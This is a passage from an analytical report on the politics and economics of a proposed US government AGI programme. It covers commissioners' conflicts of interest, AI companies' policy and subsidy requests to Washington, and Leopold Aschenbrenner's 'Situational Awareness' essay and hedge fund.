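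His USCC biography dated 10 May 2024, six months before the report, lists a fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution and describes him as "exploring opportunities in the private sector", with no employer or client named. He went on to propose the AGI programme. Someone with his experience would naturally look for work among companies that deal with the government, and people can be influenced by a job they hope to get. But the same concern applies to nearly every official who leaves Congress, and it isn't specific to AI companies.

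By the time of the 2026 report he had several business roles. USCC's *Michael Kuiken* lists them:

- He is the managing member of Silver Valley Strategies, a consultancy that advises founders, chief executives and investors on geopolitics and government.
- He advises the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy organisation funded by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.
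- He sits on Anthropic's National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council.
- He is on the board of the National Defense Industrial Association, which represents defence contractors.

Anthropic announced its council on 27 August 2025, just over nine months after the commission's report, and Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* reproduces the list of founding members. The list describes Kuiken as an adviser to Schmidt's organisation, so that role had begun by August 2025. His biography doesn't say when the consultancy started. If it already had AI clients in November 2024, that would be a stronger reason for concern than the Anthropic seat.

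Kuiken joined Anthropic's council after the commission made its recommendation, so his membership doesn't show what motivated his advice. The council consists mostly of former senators, defence officials and intelligence officials, and he would have been an obvious candidate even if he had taken no position on AGI. As a Senate aide, he led the work on passing the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, so he already favoured large public spending on technology when the Senate paid his salary.

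His Anthropic seat does matter for anything he recommended after taking it. According to CDO Magazine (2025), the council's purpose includes guiding the company's work with the US government. Josh Hodges, a former adviser to House Speaker Mike Johnson, also joined the council while serving on the commission. Hodges wasn't a commissioner in November 2024 and had no vote on the AGI recommendation. But from August 2025, both men were advising Congress on competition with China while also advising a company with a great deal to gain or lose from Congress's decisions.

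### The missing evidence about China

On the day the report came out, the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely criticised its sourcing. In the full report, which has 793 pages and 344 endnotes, he found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. None supported Helberg's statement that China was racing too. Helberg didn't reply to a request for comment from Lovely.

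Lovely also listed technical mistakes in the report. It referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and described OpenAI, a company, as a closed model. He compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear missiles. The Soviets turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

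The mistakes suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge checked the text, which is worrying for a proposal of this size. But they reveal little about China's plans, since someone can get a chatbot's name wrong and still be right about those. Lovely's own evidence on China's plans was also fairly thin. He relied partly on a 2017 Chinese government strategy whose targets for the AI industry looked like ordinary industrial growth. A seven-year-old public document is a weak guide to what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, and Lovely was careful not to claim that China wasn't racing.

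The commissioners may have had evidence they couldn't publish, since they received classified briefings and the letter to Congress mentions a classified annex for material from them. But Kuiken's description of the internal discussion makes it unlikely that the proposal was based on secret evidence. He told Axios that he had urged his colleagues to assume that China might surprise them at any time, rather than rely on the intelligence agencies to announce one day that China was further ahead than expected.

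This is the closest the commissioners come to an answer, and it relies on precaution instead of evidence. Such an argument can be sound if coming second would be a disaster and the warning might never arrive. But the same reasoning would justify a crash programme in almost any important technology, and it doesn't indicate how much to spend. Evidence can also strengthen the argument but hardly weaken it. In the Axios interview, Schriver called the timing of the news about DeepSeek, a Chinese lab whose cheap and capable model had just startled American investors, "really quite helpful" as the administration considered tighter export controls. Had the Chinese failed instead, someone who expects to be surprised could still have supposed that the real work was hidden.

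The commission was more open about reasoning in this way in its 2025 recommendation on quantum computing. It wrote that it "presumes" China is racing to build machines that can break codes and is probably concealing its best work, so readers can judge the presumption for themselves. In 2024, a commissioner who worked for a defence contractor had presented the equivalent claim about AGI to Reuters readers as fact.

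### What became of the idea

Congress doesn't appear to have established the programme. When Kuiken and Schriver spoke to Axios in early 2025, lawmakers were busy with a budget bill, and the commissioners were still taking the report around Capitol Hill. Some of the members with the most influence over science policy have since argued for a different approach. Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House science committee, argued in the op-ed *Trump sees the China threat* (2026) that the race depends on "smart policy, not government control".

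The commission soon turned to another priority. The first recommendation in its 2025 report was a new agency that would combine the export control and sanctions offices now spread across several departments. ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* reported that the members again adopted the report unanimously. Leland Miller, a commissioner whose company sells data on the Chinese economy to businesses and investors, called the new agency "our top recommendation" in Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

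The first 13 of that year's 28 recommendations cover advanced chips, quantum computing, biotechnology and industrial finance, but none openly proposes an AGI programme. Number 8, on "advanced technology competition", is classified and could still include one. The public recommendation on chips would restrict China's access by stopping Chinese customers from buying the most powerful American chips. They would have to rent them through the cloud, with checks on their identity. This would reduce chipmakers' sales and bring cloud companies more customers.

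By 2026 Kuiken was vice chair and had a new priority. He told Reuters in August that the commission's most important recommendation was a national data strategy, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), a Chinese news report on the interview. He also wanted the government to study how to treat data as an economic asset. USCC's *Two Loops*, a paper from the commission, had described China's approach as releasing open models and using AI in factories and robots. The data from those uses might give China advantages that American labs couldn't easily copy, even if American models stayed ahead on benchmarks. If that is right, reaching AGI first is a smaller part of the competition than the 2024 recommendation implied.

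The latest report, USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), came out on 18 November 2026. It has a chapter on data and another on China's attempt to control the whole AI supply chain, from chips to model weights. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary, describes the main proposals among the report's 30 recommendations, and an AGI programme isn't one of them. The commission seems to have dropped the idea without withdrawing it. This may mean little, because its recommendations change every year along with its chapters. But if the commission really expected the first country to build AGI to gain a decisive advantage, it would have had good reason to repeat the recommendation.

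The new proposals would help American AI companies in another way, without requiring public money. The commission wants Chinese open-weight models used for critical infrastructure, national security work or sensitive personal data to pass independent security assessments and get time-limited authorisation. Companies that export advanced AI chips to China would have to show that the sales don't use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs. American labs would face less competition from free Chinese models and might find it easier to get chips.

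The order of events this time was the reverse of 2024. Kuiken had been on Anthropic's council for more than a year when the commission, with him as vice chair, recommended restrictions on products that compete with Anthropic's. He disclosed the seat in his official biography, and there are serious security arguments for the restrictions that don't depend on him. Two days later, a joint report by House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) also found growing risks in Chinese models. Its first recommendation is to build an American alternative, because the United States has no open-weight model that can compete on price and performance. Anthropic would have less reason to welcome that proposal, since a free American model would compete with its own.

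## What AI companies have asked the government for

OpenAI has asked the US government for faster permits, power lines, purchase commitments, tax credits and a federal override of state AI laws, but its policy papers never ask the government to own the AI. The papers are public, so readers can compare the company's requests with its stated reasons. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, signed many of them.

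A request that benefits a company can still be sincere, since a lab that really feared Chinese AI would also want cheap electricity. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the promise of AGI arriving soon keeps money flowing into the computing infrastructure that the biggest firms depend on. That may well be the effect of such talk, but it doesn't show whether the people talking believe it. The papers are less useful for judging sincerity than for checking whether each reason supports its request, and whether another policy would address the same worry with less profit to the company.

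### From power plants to data centres

In its November 2024 blueprint, OpenAI cited the car industry, the Tennessee Valley Authority and the interstate highways as precedents alongside the Manhattan Project. Governments owned all of these except the car industry, but OpenAI wanted private investors to pay for the new power plants. It also suggested economic zones, a transmission act, energy purchase commitments, and drawing on the Navy's experience with about 100 small submarine reactors to revive civilian nuclear power. States that subsidised a project could ask for a share of the new compute for their public universities, one of the few terms that might require an AI company to give something up.

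OpenAI gave China as the reason to hurry. It pointed out that China had built as much nuclear capacity in ten years as the United States had in 40, which is a fair argument for building reactors. Its other argument was weaker. It estimated that global funds had $175 billion to invest, and warned that the money would go to Chinese-backed projects if American ones didn't attract it. When OpenAI repeated the figure in January, it linked to an earlier paper of its own. Investors also had many other options, including data centres in Europe and investments outside AI.

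OpenAI's January 2025 paper *AI in America* compared AI to the car instead of the Manhattan Project. Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 required someone to walk in front of each vehicle, and the British car industry fell behind, while American officials built roads and wrote national rules. The paper also made a new request, under which labs would volunteer their models for national security testing and the federal government would in return exempt them from state rules on the same risks.

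The proposed government backstop also became broader between the two papers. In November it covered expensive energy projects. In January OpenAI wrote that private markets might not be able to pay for "the massive amount of needed AI infrastructure", and gave power plants as one example of what the money could build. It said the government could offer purchase commitments and "credit enhancements", measures such as guarantees that make a loan safer for the lender.

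### State laws, copyright and DeepSeek

In early 2025 the White House science office invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among those who replied, according to Just Security. OpenAI's reply, Lehane (2025), is dated 13 March, less than two months after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model. In it, OpenAI cites China as a reason for nearly every proposal.

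State legislators had introduced 781 AI bills that year by Lehane's count. He argued that such laws give China an advantage because they are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. But that argument supports lighter rules, not just federal ones, because a strict federal law would burden American labs just as much. His complaint about a patchwork of 50 regimes supports uniform rules, which could be strict. OpenAI's proposal was both uniform and light. Companies that joined a voluntary partnership with the Commerce Department would be protected from state rules on frontier model security, and Congress would not replace those rules with mandatory federal ones.

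Lehane wrote that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on everything and American companies lost fair use. Fair use is the copyright doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission, and OpenAI was relying on it in court against newspapers and authors. Google, which had the same interest, told the White House that copyright and privacy laws can "impede appropriate access to data", according to Silicon Republic's *US AI Action Plan* (2025). Competition with China is a decent reason to give American labs access to the data, but a much weaker reason to give them access for free, since Congress could let labs train on any published work and require them to pay a set fee.

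Lehane compared DeepSeek to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and warned that Beijing could force it to manipulate its models or hand over user data. DeepSeek's weights are open, so a company can run R1 on its own servers without sending data to China, though the model could still have been tampered with. OpenAI asked for security rules barring data centres in friendly countries from using Chinese chips, or Chinese models that violate privacy and create security risks. These rules would also protect OpenAI from a free competitor.

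Lehane stated the commercial reasoning more openly in the passage on finance, writing that data centres take a lot of capital, "particularly for newcomers seeking to compete against established hyperscalers", meaning the largest cloud companies. He supported government purchases and guarantees, tax credits, loans and other forms of credit enhancement, and said the administration had already proposed all of these ideas. He also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act to prioritise gas turbines, transformers and switchgear for data centres. Four months earlier, the congressional commission had asked for priority ratings of this kind for the whole AI supply chain.

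OpenAI also wanted to sell more to the government. Security approval for cloud software took 12 to 18 months, and Lehane proposed a faster route with published criteria. One possible criterion was that the seller have its own AI model in the top 20 of a recognised benchmark. OpenAI would easily meet it, but a small firm with a good product built on another company's model would not, however secure its software was.

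The most ambitious request was for federal money to build custom models, trained on classified data for jobs such as nuclear work or analysing satellite images. Lehane urged the government to fund these projects at once so that its industry partners could secure chips and begin construction. Of OpenAI's requests, this is the closest to the contracts the commission had in mind. The model weights would probably have to be stored on government premises, but Lehane didn't specify who would own them.

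### The electricity gap and the chip tax credit

By autumn OpenAI had settled on electricity as its main argument. Its *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), published in September, opens with the 429 gigawatts of generating capacity that China added in 2024, about a third of all the capacity installed in the United States. In a letter to the White House science office on 27 October, Lehane (2025) compared that number with the 51 gigawatts added in the United States. He called the difference an "electron gap" and proposed a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year.

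The gap is real but smaller than it looks, because most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which run well below full output most of the time, and because China has a much larger population and industrial base to supply. The request can't be mainly for OpenAI's own use, since its planned Stargate data centres came to 10 gigawatts in total, a tenth of what Lehane wanted the country to add every year.

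The same letter asked Congress to extend the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, which subsidises chip factories, to AI data centres, AI servers and grid equipment such as transformers. The credit is worth 35% of the investment (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers*, 2025). OpenAI had announced $500 billion of investment for Stargate. If all of it qualified, the credit would be $175 billion, but some probably wouldn't, and OpenAI's partners would receive the credit on whatever they owned.

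The electricity argument supports a credit for transformer factories, which would help relieve the shortage that Lehane described, but it undercuts the credit for data centres. More data centres would add customers for the scarce electricity, and if power is what limits building, the extra money might mostly raise the price of a grid connection. Lehane argued that the data-centre credit would lower the cost of capital and draw in private investors, but that is a reason to subsidise almost any industry.

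Lehane also wanted grants, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers, especially where Chinese state support was distorting the market, as in copper and rare earths. A national reserve of these materials would guarantee producers a buyer. He also proposed a "Classified Stargate", in which private capital and the government would together build secure data centres for defence and intelligence work. One benefit, he said, was that agencies could escape "hyperscaler constraints". Amazon and Microsoft already sell classified cloud services, so OpenAI was proposing to take some of their business.

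### The backstop episode

On 5 November 2025, nine days after the letter, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke at a Wall Street Journal technology conference about how to finance chips. Lenders are nervous about them because they may be out of date within a few years. She said OpenAI was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments, and that a government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". That would make loans cheaper and let the company borrow more against the same amount of shareholders' money. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she agreed.

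Friar took back the remark within hours. She wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". Her point was that industry and government both had a role in building industrial capacity. The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout and said that if one frontier lab failed, others would take its place.

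Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then wrote on X that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers shouldn't rescue companies that make bad decisions. He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States and had not formally applied for any. He thought it might make sense for governments to build and own AI infrastructure, as long as they also received the gains.

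Altman's denial fits the October letter fairly well, because the letter asked for loan guarantees for manufacturers and a tax credit for data centres. It fits badly with the March submission, which mentioned guarantees and credit enhancement directly after the sentence about how much capital data centres need. "Guarantees" could have meant promises to buy computing time, since Lehane mentioned them together with government purchases, but "credit enhancement" has no similarly innocent meaning. Friar had described more plainly a type of help that OpenAI had endorsed for the industry eight months earlier. None of this shows that the company was negotiating a guarantee for its own debts.

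Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the White House about the episode on 18 November 2025. OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of the year, more than three times its revenue, and Warren suspected it of deliberately tying itself to the government and the wider economy so that no administration could let it fail. Her evidence for a deliberate strategy was thin, and she misread one of the requests. She wrote that OpenAI wanted Defense Production Act guarantees that could support its data centres, but Lehane had requested them for makers of metals and grid equipment. Whether or not OpenAI had such a strategy, its losses made it the kind of borrower that gains most from a guarantee.

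### OpenAI's papers of 2026

OpenAI changed its main argument again in April 2026, from China to superintelligence. Its 13-page *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) covered everything from the tax system to the length of the working day, according to Goldman's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) highlighted its proposals for a public wealth fund, a safety net that reacts quickly to job losses, and faster building of the grid. The wealth fund could cost OpenAI money if the company had to pay into it. Faster grid building would help its business, and a critic in Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* complained that the promised abundance "conveniently requires building the very infrastructure it's selling".

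OpenAI called the ideas "early and exploratory". It offered people who would develop them research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. Some later research backing these policies will therefore come from people OpenAI has supported, so readers may want to check how it was funded.

In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a safety law that would require the most capable models to go through a federal evaluation before release, with annual outside audits and rules for protecting unreleased weights. The evaluator would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. In 2025 OpenAI had wanted all such testing to be voluntary, so this was a concession. But CAISI could only recommend changes, not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the company could release the model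 anyway.

OpenAI still wanted Congress to override state laws on the same risks. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the blogger thezvi found the proposal much better than expected and was willing to seriously consider a deal like it, but was wary of the override. Thezvi worried that lawmakers had already weakened the state bills to get them passed, that Congress might weaken them further, and that once states had lost their powers, nobody could be sure Congress would act again.

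Two other requests in the June blueprint would bring OpenAI business. The company wanted public investment in "compute, energy, and infrastructure" and a ban on federal agencies using frontier models that hadn't passed a recognised safety evaluation. The ban would probably shut out most Chinese open-weight models. There is a good security reason for it, and it would also leave OpenAI with fewer competitors for federal customers.

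Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, went further in September. He called for mandatory national rules and for shared standards on when AI development should slow down or stop, and he endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to support. This request is at least partly against OpenAI's interest. The rules would apply to the handful of labs at the frontier and exempt startups, which can less easily afford audits, so the usual suspicion that an incumbent is using regulation to keep out newcomers doesn't apply very well.

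In March 2025, the company gave China as the reason for overriding state laws, but Lehane's September 2026 article doesn't mention China. The June blueprint argued for a single federal law on the grounds that the risks of frontier AI are national and international. The company may have had several good reasons all along and changed the emphasis as its models improved. It may also have chosen whichever reason its audience was most likely to accept. Either way, China seems not to have been essential to the request.

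### Where companies disagree about chip exports

On 6 March 2025, Anthropic responded to the same White House consultation as OpenAI and made a similar request for electricity. It asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, and warned that without it American developers might have to move their work abroad, where foreign governments could steal it more easily. In a July report, *Build AI in America*, it put the need at 50 gigawatts or more by 2028. Both companies would use the power, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm that the country needs it.

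The two labs differed on chip exports. The Biden administration had just issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers by how many advanced AI chips they could buy. OpenAI wanted to keep China in the bottom tier but move many more countries into the top one and abolish the limits on how much compute they could have. Lehane said openly that he was applying a "commercial growth lens". Anthropic wanted the rule tightened. It asked the government to control the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with existing limits on sales to China, and to reduce the number of chips middle-tier countries could buy without a licence.

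Each company's position suits its business. OpenAI had a huge consumer business to expand abroad, and its 2024 blueprint had already described possible data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses and had less to gain from consumer markets in middle-tier countries, while keeping chips from Chinese labs would weaken its competitors. Publicly, OpenAI said it wanted the world to build on American AI before it built on Chinese AI. Anthropic said it expected extremely capable systems by late 2026 or early 2027 and wanted the United States and its allies to have them first. Both companies could be right, since selling models to Brazil is compatible with withholding chips from China.

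Nvidia sells the chips, so it loses customers directly under export controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025, arguing that they had pushed Chinese buyers towards domestic suppliers such as Huawei and given those suppliers a reason to improve. Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion. The disagreement depends partly on how quickly Chinese chipmakers would have improved without the controls, which neither company is well placed to judge impartially.

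The industry's shared position is closer to Nvidia's. In June, Mike Flynn testified to the Senate for the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose 80 members include chipmakers, cloud companies and frontier labs (Flynn, 2026, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*). He opposed the Chip Security Act, which would make companies track the location of exported AI chips, arguing that foreign buyers would suspect American control over their equipment. He noted that US semiconductor companies made about three-quarters of their sales abroad in 2023 and spent much of the revenue on research at home.

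Flynn wanted more export controls on chipmaking machines. American toolmakers already face strict limits on selling to China, but competitors in allied countries can sell equipment there that American companies can't, so he asked Washington to get the allies to adopt matching rules. The association thus opposed a restriction that would burden its members' sales and supported one that would burden their foreign rivals. His reason is still sound, because if China can buy the same machine from another country, American companies lose the sale and China still gets the technology.

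Flynn also asked Congress to extend the tax credit for chip factories, which was due to stop accepting new projects at the end of 2026, and to expand it to cover semiconductor materials. He didn't ask for it to cover data centres, although OpenAI is a member of the association. He used China's 429 gigawatts to argue for spending on the grid, but his source was Lehane's October letter, so the association's figure isn't independent of OpenAI's.

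### The requests by type

| Benefit | Request | Who asked | Public reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Commitments to buy energy from private plants | OpenAI, November 2024 | China is building power faster |
| Contracts | Custom models for classified work | Lehane for OpenAI, March 2025 | These tasks have no commercial market |
| Contracts | "Classified Stargate" data centres | Lehane for OpenAI, October 2025 | Agencies are short of secure compute |
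| Subsidies | Credit enhancement for AI infrastructure | OpenAI, January 2025 | Private money may not be enough |
| Subsidies | Chip factory tax credit for data centres | Lehane for OpenAI, October 2025 | Cheaper capital would speed up building |
| Subsidies | More time to claim the chip factory credit | Flynn for ITI, June 2026 | Factories take years to plan |
| Protection | Priority orders for turbines and transformers | Lehane for OpenAI, March 2025 | Shortages delay data centres |
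| Protection | Tighter limits on chips for China | Anthropic, March 2025 | The US and its allies should have powerful AI first |
| Protection | Matching allied controls on chipmaking machines | Flynn for ITI, June 2026 | China can buy from allies instead |
| Protection | No unevaluated models in federal agencies | OpenAI, June 2026 | Government systems need trusted models |

Overriding state laws and defending fair use would save every American lab money without Treasury payments or restrictions on competitors, so these requests don't belong in any of the three groups.

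None of these companies asked for an AGI project that the government would own. Altman came closest when he suggested that governments might build and own AI infrastructure, but he meant data centres, and a government that owned those could still rent the models running in them. Under "Classified Stargate", private investors would provide much of the funding. The requests therefore fit the labs' commercial interest, but people who think governments are bad at building software would ask for the same things.

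### Lobbying

OpenAI and Anthropic spend very little on federal lobbying compared with what they ask for. According to disclosures to Congress, OpenAI spent $1.76 million in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic spent $720,000, up from $280,000. In 2025 each spent roughly $3 million. Meta, which also trains large models but has many other interests in Washington, spent more than $24 million in 2024.

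These totals leave out most of the political money. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that a growing number of outside groups were trying to shape AI policy, and accepted a responsibility to be clear about its own advocacy. Its president, Greg Brockman, is one of the main donors to Leading the Future, a political fund that launched in 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes strict state regulation of AI. Brockman's donations are personal and don't count as lobbying by OpenAI, though he owns a large stake in the company.

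## Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay and his investment fund

Unlike the labs, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would take charge of AGI, and he argued that it should. He also announced an investment firm when he published his essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The firm became a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, and held $45 billion in assets at its peak in July 2026. But the fund bet mostly on companies that supply private AI data centres, and some of its holdings would lose value if the government took over the labs.

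### The argument for "The Project"

Aschenbrenner starts from the growth in compute, which he measures in orders of magnitude (tenfold increases). In *Situational Awareness* he expected AI to earn big technology companies more than $100 billion a year by 2025 or 2026, and to beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving. He thought that by 2027 or 2028 companies would be training models on clusters that cost more than $100 billion, and AI agents would be taking over software engineering and other office work.

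Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would then follow quickly, because a hundred million copies of an AGI could do AI research and make a decade's progress in a year. He expected superintelligence by 2030. He thought a lead of a few months might decide a war, and that the whole US arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s.

Aschenbrenner then claimed that a startup can't keep its weights from Chinese spies. Protecting them would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff, limits on their freedom to leave and guards at the data centres. He thought the need for security was almost enough on its own to require a government project.

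In Aschenbrenner's argument, China is both the main rival and the country most likely to steal the model weights. He wanted the United States to be far enough ahead that it could give up some of its lead for safety, for example by delaying a training run for three months. Competing labs would find it hard to agree on such a delay, and it would achieve little if China already had the weights.

Finally, Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would step in, late and clumsily. He compared this to the spring of 2020, when American officials ignored COVID-19 for weeks and Congress then appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He expected frightening demonstrations, such as an AI that hacked critical systems, to have a similar effect. He thought officials would start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Congress would then appropriate trillions of dollars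 for chips and power, and the labs, the major cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture.

Private companies make parts for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a complete one. In a footnote in the chapter, Aschenbrenner remarks that his version of the AGI project is "unprecedentedly privatized" by that standard. Companies in such a joint venture might keep much of their value, and so might their shareholders.

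### Where the forecast becomes a recommendation

Aschenbrenner forecasts that the government will control AGI development in some form by 2028. He recommends that it start soon, writing that "If the government project is inevitable, earlier seems better." He argues that two extra years would give officials time to learn the subject, improve security and build a working merged lab.

Aschenbrenner also wanted the Senate to confirm the new project's key officials, because Congress had known nothing about the original Manhattan Project. He suggested an alliance like the Quebec Agreement, under which Britain and the United States pooled their nuclear work, and an offer to share the peaceful benefits with countries that gave up their own superintelligence projects. He was confident that the government would handle safety better than startups would, but he wasn't confident that it would handle safety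 well.

Aschenbrenner's call for an early start on a state AGI project depends on his forecast that the government will eventually take over AGI development. If he is right, an orderly takeover is better than a panicked one. Otherwise, he has to show that a state project would be better than private labs under strict rules, and he spends only a short passage on that. He writes that regulation might work if AI developed slowly, but that an intelligence explosion would be more like fighting a war. A widely read forecast of a race could also help start that race.

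In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach goes too far in accusing Aschenbrenner of calling for the largest peacetime nationalisation of industry in American history. Aschenbrenner wrote that the project didn't need to look like literal nationalisation, though he added that it might.

### Why a takeover need not follow

Critics can accept nearly all of these premises and still reject the last step. Even if spending on AI grows a hundredfold, AGI arrives, and no army can compete without it, governments might not need a Manhattan Project to get it. Armies also can't compete without electricity, steel, explosives and computers. Yet governments bought electricity from a largely private industry rather than running a Manhattan Project for it, and they often weren't that industry's biggest customer.

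They could do this because they only had to guard the last few steps of making a weapon. Anyone can buy electricity and aluminium, but a country without the blueprints and the right engineers can't build a B-2 bomber. Nuclear weapons are unusual in that the state oversees most of their supply chain.

The disagreement is about how much work it takes to turn a trained model into a military capability. If it takes a lot, agencies can buy an ordinary commercial model and keep secret only the data and tools they combine it with. If it takes very little, anyone who has the model's weights effectively has the military capability too. Some of Aschenbrenner's own evidence from 2024 suggested that it takes a lot. He called the chatbots of the time "hobbled" and noted that GPT-4 could solve about 2% of the problems in a software engineering test by itself, but 14–23% with an outside company's agent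 software.

That evidence is weaker now, because the models do much of this work themselves. The comparison with electricity is also imperfect, since a model, unlike a power station, can be copied onto a hard drive. Still, the comparison is a good reason to doubt that a takeover is inevitable. Aschenbrenner's forecast is most likely to be right in its vaguest form, in which a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing would count as the project. But the Pentagon could have such a relationship with several competing labs, so the vague forecast gives little support to a crash programme.

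### The forecast in late 2026

The deadline for the project is still two years away, but some of the earlier steps should have happened by now, and the commercial ones mostly have. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a New Yorker article in which Stephen Witt credits Aschenbrenner with correctly predicting that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defence budget, that AI would outperform people with PhDs at intellectual tasks, and that AI companies would face Chinese espionage.

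US officials began to talk about taking control of AI roughly when Aschenbrenner had predicted they would. During the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, and reportedly suggested that it would let him force the company to hand over its technology on the Pentagon's terms. In October, Ackerman (2026) demanded public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, arguing that oligarchs shouldn't control a weapon of mass destruction. Aschenbrenner had made much the same argument about chief executives.

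But the labs haven't merged, and Congress hasn't appropriated trillions for a project. Anthropic has instead sold shares to the public. Aschenbrenner thought the discovery of Chinese spying would probably help trigger the takeover, but so far it hasn't. Hegseth's threat is also weaker support than it may seem, because it came out of a dispute over the terms of one contract, not a plan to build AGI before China.

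### What he disclosed, and how the fund grew

Aschenbrenner published the essay two months after OpenAI dismissed him. The journalist Max Read, in *A new A.I. influencer is producing some of the most criminal charts*, describes a "well-executed roll-out" that included a long podcast interview and the announcement of an investment firm. The announcement named four backers: Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub; the investor Daniel Gross; and Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. Aschenbrenner thus disclosed his commercial interest at the time, but the chapter on the project doesn't mention the firm, so someone who read only that chapter could easily have missed it.

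Aschenbrenner announced a firm that would back startups, but according to Fortune (2026), the hedge fund bet on publicly traded companies instead. This changes the firm's commercial interest, because a startup investor may wait ten years for a return, while a hedge fund can gain within a day if other investors become more excited about AI. Two of the original backers, Friedman and Gross, have since taken senior AI jobs at Meta, which trains its own models.

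Reports differ on when the fund started. *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) gives July 2024, while *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026) gives November 2024 and a starting sum of just over $100 million. Aschenbrenner may have founded the fund in July and begun trading in November. By October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Faisal puts its assets above $4 billion at the start of 2026 and at roughly ten times that by June.

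Borrowing produced part of this growth and then nearly destroyed the fund. Son reports leverage of up to 400%. If that means $4 of shares for every $1 of investors' money, a 17% fall in the shares wipes out about two-thirds of that money. AI stocks fell much further than that in July 2026, and the fund's lenders demanded cash. *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) reports that the fund sold Citadel, an investment firm, the shares it had bought with borrowed money.

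In a letter to investors dated 24 November 2026, Aschenbrenner reported that the fund lost 65% in the third quarter and gained 88.5% in the year to September. The fund has stopped borrowing, suspended short selling (bets that a share will fall) and closed to new money for now, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026).

### What the filings show

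US law requires large investment managers to list many of their holdings every quarter on Form 13F. The rule applies to managers with at least $100 million in the relevant securities, who have 45 days after the quarter ends to file, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2026). A manager may therefore have sold everything on the list by the time anyone reads it.

Situational Awareness' first filing, *Form 13F-HR* (2025), lists the fund's holdings on 31 December 2024, six weeks after the congressional commission recommended an AGI programme. A year later the fund reported holdings of $5.52 billion, a third more than in the previous quarter, according to 13Radar's *Situational Awareness Lp 13F Filings, Portfolio & Analysis*. Superinvestors' *Leopold Aschenbrenner* lists large stakes in Core Scientific, IREN and Applied Digital, which run data centres and have roots in bitcoin mining. The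 fund also owned shares in the memory-chip maker SanDisk, the gas producer EQT and Kilroy Realty, a West Coast office landlord.

Aschenbrenner's fund reported a total of $13.7 billion for 31 March 2026. The total in its latest filing, for 30 September, was $1.58 billion, according to *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the investor letter.

None of these totals measures the size of the fund, because a 13F leaves out short positions, shares listed only abroad, stakes in private companies, cash and debt. In this case it left out a great deal. *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (Faber, 2026) reported that the fund was losing money in July on shares in the Korean memory-chip maker SK Hynix and on short positions in software companies such as Adobe, and was trying to sell a private stake in Anthropic. 晓静 also lists the Japanese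 memory-chip maker Kioxia and Fluidstack, a private company that builds computing clusters.

Options make the totals even harder to interpret. A put option gains value when a share price falls, and a call option gains value when it rises. Managers must report the value of the shares that an option covers, not the price of the option. Suppose a fund pays $5 million for puts on a million shares priced at $100 each. The 13F will list a $100 million holding, which a careless reader will mistake for a bet that the share price will rise.

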